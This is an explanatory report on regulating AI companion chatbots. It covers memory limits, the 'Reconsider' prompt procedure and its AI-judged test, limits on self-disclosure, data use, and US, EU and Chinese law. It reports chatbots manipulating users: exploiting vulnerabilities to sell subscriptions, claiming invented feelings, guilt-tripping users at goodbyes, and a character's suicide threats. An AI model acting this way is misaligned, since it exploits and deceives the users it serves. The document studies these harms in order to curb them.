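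Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour in harmful ways. According to EPR, a European network of disability service providers, the ban covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Neither feeling boring nor loneliness alone is on that list. The sale would therefore fit this provision better if the user were 14 or had a disability that made the pitch harder to resist. De Freitas and colleagues note that adolescents make up a large share of companion users and may be more open to emotional influence. A company that remembers a teenager's insecurities and uses them to sell subscriptions is at greater legal risk than one that does the same to an adult, although the teenager's case would still need evidence of significant harm.

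## Design constraints on memory and disclosure

Article 5 of the EU AI Act leaves most everyday manipulation by chatbots legal, so protection against it depends mainly on narrower laws and on how companies design their products. Companies can limit what a chatbot stores, which stored details it uses, which it mentions, what it says about itself, and what happens to the data. Each needs its own limit, because a user who permits one hasn't necessarily permitted the others. A user might be glad for a chatbot to store the date of her father's operation and keep its replies brief that week, but not want it to mention the operation while she works on a spreadsheet. She might welcome a question about the operation but object if the company used her answer to sell her insurance.

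### What the chatbot stores

A chatbot can't bring up a detail it never stored, and nobody can steal that detail. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, applies this idea to children. From July 2027, companion chatbots must keep "persistent conversational memory" off by default for users under 18, and only a parent will be able to turn it on, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The rules are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. A company can store their past chats for them to continue later if it doesn't use those chats to build lasting profiles. It can apparently also leave memory on by default if it adds effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to subjects the company considers risky for children.

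The law defines persistent memory as the use of earlier conversations in later ones, but exempts information needed to keep a child safe or to "enable user preferences". The exemption for preferences could be large. A note that a girl likes short answers clearly records a preference. A company might argue that a note saying she likes to talk about her parents' divorce also records a preference, although this seems to be the kind of memory the law is meant to restrict.

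A milder option is to delete details after a set time. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of a 2026 companion-chatbot bill describes an "ephemeral mode" that permanently deletes conversations within 48 hours. SB 1119 as enacted has no such mode. With a 48-hour limit, a remark from Monday would be gone by Wednesday, the day before the father's operation. Matching the limit to the kind of detail would make more sense. One person Guo and colleagues interviewed preferred that the chatbot not remember a temporary mood at all, but said that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough". The chatbot should remember a peanut allergy until the user deletes it.

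If a system stores less, users have to repeat themselves, which is tedious when they are working on a spreadsheet and can be painful when they are explaining a diagnosis. New users would probably lose little closeness, since memory added little in the trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues, but people with established companions could lose a history they value.

To check whether a storage limit works, auditors could tell the chatbot an invented detail from a test account, delete it or let it expire, and then look for it in the memory settings, the data export and later replies. If they found it, the limit would have failed. Failing to find it would be much weaker evidence that the limit had worked, because the company could still hold a copy that the chatbot doesn't use, so auditors would also need access to the company's databases and backups.

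### What the chatbot uses and mentions

A chatbot with limited storage still has to decide what to do with the details it keeps. Guo and colleagues designed a procedure for making that decision, called Reconsider, after interviewing 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. Six took part in an exploratory round. The other eight described particular times when a chatbot had remembered something, forgotten it or brought it up unasked.

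Interviewees liked some uses of memory and objected to others. One liked being asked, "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?", because the question continued a shared activity without announcing that the chatbot remembered it. Another described a character who silently put her hand in his pocket, repeating a familiar gesture from their story. Interviewees also complained about chatbots that returned to painful subjects after they had tried to move on. One had opened a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of it.

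Users also complained about what chatbots concluded from remembered details. One chatbot treated a user as introverted in every situation because she sometimes was. Another invented a romantic history for a character, and the user had to tell it, "That episode does not exist." Even a correct detail could become tiresome, as when a chatbot kept making a fuss about a character's green agate watch.

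#### Five checks and four ways to respond

Reconsider is a set of written instructions that the model receives along with the user's stored history and current message. It tells the model to use the smallest amount of history that still lets it take the message seriously. For each stored detail, the model goes through five checks in order:

1. Validity: Whose information is it, how old is it, and is it still true? A newer statement from the user replaces an older one.
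2. Boundary and permission: Does the user allow this use now? If she has asked the chatbot not to mention something, hints and metaphors are out too.
3. Marginal value: What would go wrong without the detail? The reply might miss the question, make an unsuitable suggestion, or lose continuity that the user expects. A similar word or mood isn't a good enough reason to use it.
4. Present justification: Why is now the right time? The user may have asked about the past, or the matter may still be going on.
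5. Scope: How much does the detail really support? One bad night doesn't show that somebody is an anxious person.

A good result on one check can't make up for a bad result on another, so the model leaves out a detail the user has ruled out, however useful it would be. The model then handles each detail in one of four ways. The examples are about the user who returns on Friday with her spreadsheet.

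| Mode | What the model does | Possible reply on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Drops the detail without hinting at it | Fixes the spreadsheet |
| Scoped-Implicit | Lets the detail shape the reply without mentioning it | Fixes the spreadsheet and keeps the explanation short |
| Scoped-Explicit | Mentions the detail, without saying "I remember" | "How did your father's operation go?" |
| Ask-First | Asks permission without revealing the detail | "Is there anything from earlier this week you'd like to pick up?" |

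The checks narrow the choice but don't always settle it. The operation was only yesterday, which is a reason to ask about it now. But she can fix a spreadsheet without being asked about the operation, and whether she would feel a loss of continuity if the question never came depends on what she expects from the chatbot. A companion should probably ask, and an assistant could reasonably skip the question. Under the scope check, neither should say that she must have been frightened, because she never said so.

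#### The test with AI judges

Guo and colleagues tested Reconsider on 80 invented scenarios based on the interviews, each with some background about a user and a new message. Five models answered every scenario twice, once with the full procedure and once with only brief rules, such as not inventing any history, which produced 400 pairs of replies. Two AI judges, GPT-6 Pro and Fable 5.1, chose the better reply in each pair or said they couldn't distinguish them. The judges didn't know which reply used the full procedure or which model had written the pair.

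The net preference is the percentage of pairs in which a judge preferred Reconsider, minus the percentage in which it preferred the brief rules:

GPT-6 Pro: 36.5 − 21.3 ≈ 15 points

Fable 5.1: 50.8 − 28.0 ≈ 23 points

The results varied a great deal between models:

| Model writing the replies | Net preference, GPT-6 Pro judging | Net preference, Fable 5.1 judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −6.2 | +17.5 |
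| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +21.2 | +38.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | +17.5 | +17.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +41.2 | +35.0 |

Only Gemini and DeepSeek improved reliably according to both judges. The judges often disagreed. They gave the same verdict on 55% of pairs, compared with about 32% expected by chance from how often each judge gave each verdict (kappa = 0.34). When both picked a winner, they picked the same one only 68% of the time. They disagreed most often on replies by GPT-5.6 Terra, which comes from the same company as one of the judges.

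The brief rules were also a weak baseline. Reconsider contains general advice about conversation and style as well as its rules on memory, and either could explain why the judges preferred it. Guo and colleagues therefore used DeepSeek and Claude to compare Reconsider with a version that lacked only the memory rules. Reconsider's lead fell to 5.6 points with GPT-6 Pro and 7.5 with Fable 5.1, which could easily be chance in 160 pairs. For DeepSeek, the lead was only about 10 points, compared with 35 to 41 in the main test, so most of its improvement may have come from the general advice.

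No companion users judged the replies, although Guo and colleagues plan to ask some. The scenarios came from the same interviews as the procedure, which probably helped the procedure perform well. The test is better evidence that developers can turn users' complaints into workable instructions than that users would prefer the resulting replies.

#### A success, a failure and a disagreement

The procedure's effect is clearer in individual replies. In one scenario, a user had spent two weeks worrying about an exam, thought it had gone well and wanted a relaxing evening to celebrate. With the brief rules, DeepSeek suggested putting aside "the exam, the sleeplessness, and those worries about 'possibly failing'". With Reconsider, it congratulated the user, mentioned only "recent tension" and suggested a meal, an undemanding film or a walk. Both judges preferred the second reply, since telling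 someone to forget a worry reminds them of it.

In the failure, a user was losing sleep over "that thing", and the stored history contained two likely causes, a delayed team project and a lease renewal. With the brief rules, Grok named both and asked which one the user meant. With Reconsider, it said it couldn't guess and asked the user to explain, even though the procedure explicitly allows a model to offer a few possibilities in a case like this. Both judges preferred the reply that named both causes. Instructions to be careful with memory can make a chatbot unhelpful even when they warn against this.

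The judges disagreed about two replies to a user who felt they were "going back to how I used to be" and wanted help working out which situation they meant. With Reconsider, GPT-5.6 Terra listed the three old habits recorded in its notes. With the brief rules, it also suggested feelings that might be behind them, such as a fear of bothering others. GPT-6 Pro preferred the reply that stayed close to the notes, while Fable 5.1 found the more detailed reply more useful. Both positions are reasonable, and the user's own reaction would be the best way to choose between them.

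#### Why a prompt is not a barrier

Reconsider can tell a model to ignore a detail, but the detail is still in the model's context and can still affect the reply. Guo and colleagues point out that reliable exclusion would need a separate stage that removes forbidden details before the model writes anything:

stored notes → filter → permitted notes → model → reply

If the filter removes the note about the father, the model can't leak that fact unless it guesses it or finds it elsewhere, such as in an old summary the filter missed. Simple software can enforce some rules, such as a ban on every note the user has placed under "family". Judging whether a note suits the moment still requires a model, which will make mistakes. Removing too much also causes problems. If the filter hides a peanut allergy because health is a sensitive subject, the chatbot may suggest food that contains peanuts.

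A filter is also much easier to check than a prompt. An auditor can inspect a log of what reached the model and see whether it included the forbidden note. With a prompt, the auditor has to sample replies and look for signs of the note, and there may be none even if the note influenced the replies. This is a serious weakness, because a user who says "don't mention my father" may also not want the chatbot to adjust its replies because of him. As Guo and colleagues write, "Implicit use is still use". A well-designed control would let users choose separately whether the chatbot may keep the note, use it silently and talk about it.

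#### Why asking permission can backfire

One interviewee wanted the chatbot to ask before using anything it remembered. Others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it stored. Nobody in the interviews argued against being asked, but that doesn't show that most users would want to be asked every time. Frequent questions would interrupt the conversation, and they could also cause the harm they were meant to prevent, because "May I bring up your father's operation?" reminds the user of the operation whatever she answers.

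Reconsider proposes asking a question that is easy to decline and doesn't reveal the detail. This protects the user better but tells her less about what she is agreeing to. If the chatbot asks whether she'd like to return to something from earlier in the week, she may say yes thinking of her budget when the chatbot means something else. Standing permissions partly avoid this problem. A user could decide once that family news is welcome in ordinary chats but not at work or at bedtime, and the chatbot would then need to ask only about cases her choice didn't cover.

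Testers can check these controls by setting a rule on a test account and then creating situations in which the chatbot is likely to break it. They should count hints as well as direct mentions as violations, and test whether saying "no" has a lasting effect or the chatbot asks again the next day.

### What the chatbot says about itself

The chatbot's remark that it had been uneasy since Monday needs a different kind of limit, because the problem is what the chatbot says about itself. A company could ban such claims, allow them in clearly labelled fiction, or allow them when the user has chosen a character. Such a claim could come up when a user asks, "Were you worried about my father?"

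| Rule | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Ban on invented experience | "I don't follow events between our chats. How is he doing?" |
| Labelled fiction | Under the heading "Story": "I paced the harbour all night." |
| User-chosen persona | "I paced the harbour all night," from a fisherman she created |

The ban is the easiest rule to understand, and it prevents false beliefs and unfounded guilt. A chatbot can still be warm by asking good questions and responding carefully to the answers. It can also say truthfully that many people find the waiting hardest. Jang and colleagues found that a machine-like counsellor did better when it described other people's experiences than when it claimed them as its own. But a ban would have some drawbacks, because self-disclosure can make emotional support more effective, and some users enjoy a companion with a life story.

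Read strictly, a rule against claiming emotion would forbid "I'm glad he's recovering", which most people would take as politeness. So developers could allow conventional phrases like this and forbid claims about particular events or states, such as a childhood, a sleepless night or a week of worry. Claims about what the chatbot did between chats are the easiest to check, because the company's logs record whether any process was running and what it did. Testers could look for the other forbidden claims by running conversations like those in AnthroBench, and have people review borderline remarks.

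Labels allow more freedom, but they address only part of the problem. A heading that marks a story as fiction should stop a user from believing that the chatbot has a father, but she may still feel guilty when the chatbot begs her to stay. Frequent labels would also spoil a story for someone who already knows it is fiction. Auditors can easily confirm that a label appears, but they would have to question users to learn whether it changed their beliefs.

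A user-chosen persona is less intrusive because the user has agreed to the fiction. But the user has to agree to the character's behaviour as well as its biography. Choosing a troubled character from a menu isn't the same as agreeing to suicide threats like the one in Chen and Hiniker's interviews. Before a chat begins, the product could show whether the character gets jealous, asks for reassurance or objects to goodbyes, and let the user turn each of these off.

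A ban seems the best default for an assistant, since someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet has not asked for a character. User-chosen fiction respects more of what people want from a companion, provided that the fiction stops when they make a purchase or say goodbye. Testers could check how the companion handles goodbyes by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' audit.

Some companies already set similar limits. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic distinguishes role-play that a user has set up from sincere claims. Businesses can give Claude a persona, but Claude may not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under that section, the models should support users' connections with other people and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance.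 Both documents describe intended behavior, so the models still need to be tested.

### What the company does with the data

A user can trust a chatbot completely and still have reason to distrust the company that owns it. Chiu and Foote separate horizontal privacy, which concerns other people or the companion, from vertical privacy, which concerns the company. When someone messages a human friend through an app, these involve two different parties, but a conversation with a companion goes to both the companion and the company. Many of their interviewees felt uncertain or powerless about what the company could do with their data, even when they felt safe confiding in the chatbot.

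A company could sell what a user confides even if the chatbot never mentions it again, so limits on the chatbot's behaviour are not enough. SB 1119 therefore restricts the company directly. It bans companies from selling personal information that a child reveals to a companion chatbot, and from using what the child says about herself in chats to target advertising. Any other use must be necessary for purposes such as providing the service or keeping users safe.

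The advertising rule has an exception for goods and services that a child shows interest in during the current session. If a boy says he wants running shoes, the company can show him an advertisement for shoes, as long as it labels the advertisement and doesn't add the information to a profile. If he says he feels fat, the exception doesn't clearly apply, since he hasn't shown interest in a product. Cases between these two are difficult to decide, such as a boy who asks whether running would help him lose weight.

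Such limits reduce companies' income, and companies may respond by charging users more or offering less for free. Limits on training could also slow improvements, because private conversations show where a chatbot fails. Companies could recover some of that data by asking users for separate permission, although those who agree may not be typical.

An outsider can test for targeted advertising with pairs of otherwise identical accounts. One account tells the companion about an invented illness and the other doesn't, and the tester compares the advertisements each account gets over several weeks. The test wouldn't detect a private sale of the data or its use in training, so auditors would again need to see the company's records.

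Letting people take their data with them is a different kind of protection, which would make switching easier because a new companion could read the exported notes. It would also create a new risk, because a single file may contain years of confidences. Companies would need to check carefully who was requesting it.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The main American laws now in force regulate companion chatbots mostly through notices and crisis protocols. Newer American laws and China's rules go further.

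| Law | Status | Memory and data | What the chatbot may say | Notices and crisis support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | No limit on memory | No general limit on claimed feelings | Both |
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | Memory is part of the definition, but the law doesn't limit it | No limit on claimed feelings | Both |
| California SB 1119 | Main duties start on 1 July 2027 | Memory off by default for children, with limits on advertising and data use | No claims to children of emotion, consciousness or a special understanding | Both, for children |
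| China's interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Users can copy and delete chats; limits on sharing and training | No emotional manipulation or extraction of personal information | Both |

#### California and New York

SB 243 requires companies to disclose that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. They must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and referring users at risk to crisis services (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These provisions would not stop a chatbot from telling an adult that it had worried about her father all week.

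AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that retains information from earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. The law doesn't restrict these features. It requires only a crisis protocol and regular notices that the user isn't communicating with a human. Because the definition joins the three features with "and", a company might escape these duties by removing memory, even if its chatbot still professed love to users.

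Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a second New York law, S9051B, will ban a dozen kinds of "unsafe" chatbot feature for under-18s from 1 January 2027. The banned features include pretending to be human, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law also covers users whose age the company hasn't checked, and it isn't limited to products sold as companions. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

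SB 1119 contains the most detailed rules on simulated disclosure. Companies will have to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from telling a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". The same duty covers expressing romantic interest in the child, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, and discouraging breaks, which would include many emotional replies to goodbyes. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported the bill, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

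Penalties under SB 1119 can reach $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million. Independent audits start by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which may include many companion companies, are exempt until 2032.

Under SB 1119, California's companion law may also protect children less in the first half of 2027 than it does now. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hourly reminders. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they are signed, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion, but the replacement duties don't start until July 2027.

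#### China

China's measures apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, customer service and similar tools that don't provide such interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures forbid companies to encourage emotional dependence or to manipulate users emotionally into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members.

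The measures also forbid content that induces users to reveal personal information or extracts it from them. This ban comes closer than the American laws to regulating elicited disclosure. Read literally, it could cover any personal question, including how a user's father is, so its effect will depend on how strictly the authorities apply it. Another article requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and forbids it from obstructing the user by continuing the conversation. A companion that answered "goodbye" with "You're leaving already?" could break this rule even if the user suffered no serious harm, whereas Article 5 of the EU AI Act would require such harm.

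Companies need explicit consent to share people's chats with others, unless the law provides otherwise. They need separate consent to train models on the sensitive personal information in those chats. The fines are small, at no more than RMB 200,000 (about $30,000), but the authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a company to stop providing the service.

#### Replika and the US federal government

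European data protection law was not written for AI companions, but it applies to the conversations they store. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million after finding that Luka had no proper legal basis for processing people's data, had not explained the processing adequately and had no effective age checks. The decision did not forbid Replika from remembering users or claiming to have feelings.

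The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test and run companion chatbots, including how they use personal information from conversations. The inquiry set no design rules. In October 2026, Levy said Congress was doing little to regulate AI while states were using their own consumer protection laws. Eight states sued OpenAI that month, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

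Adults may still benefit from some of the rules for children. Under SB 1119, a company that doesn't determine its users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children. An adult using such a service would have memory off by default, and the chatbot could not claim to have worried about her father.
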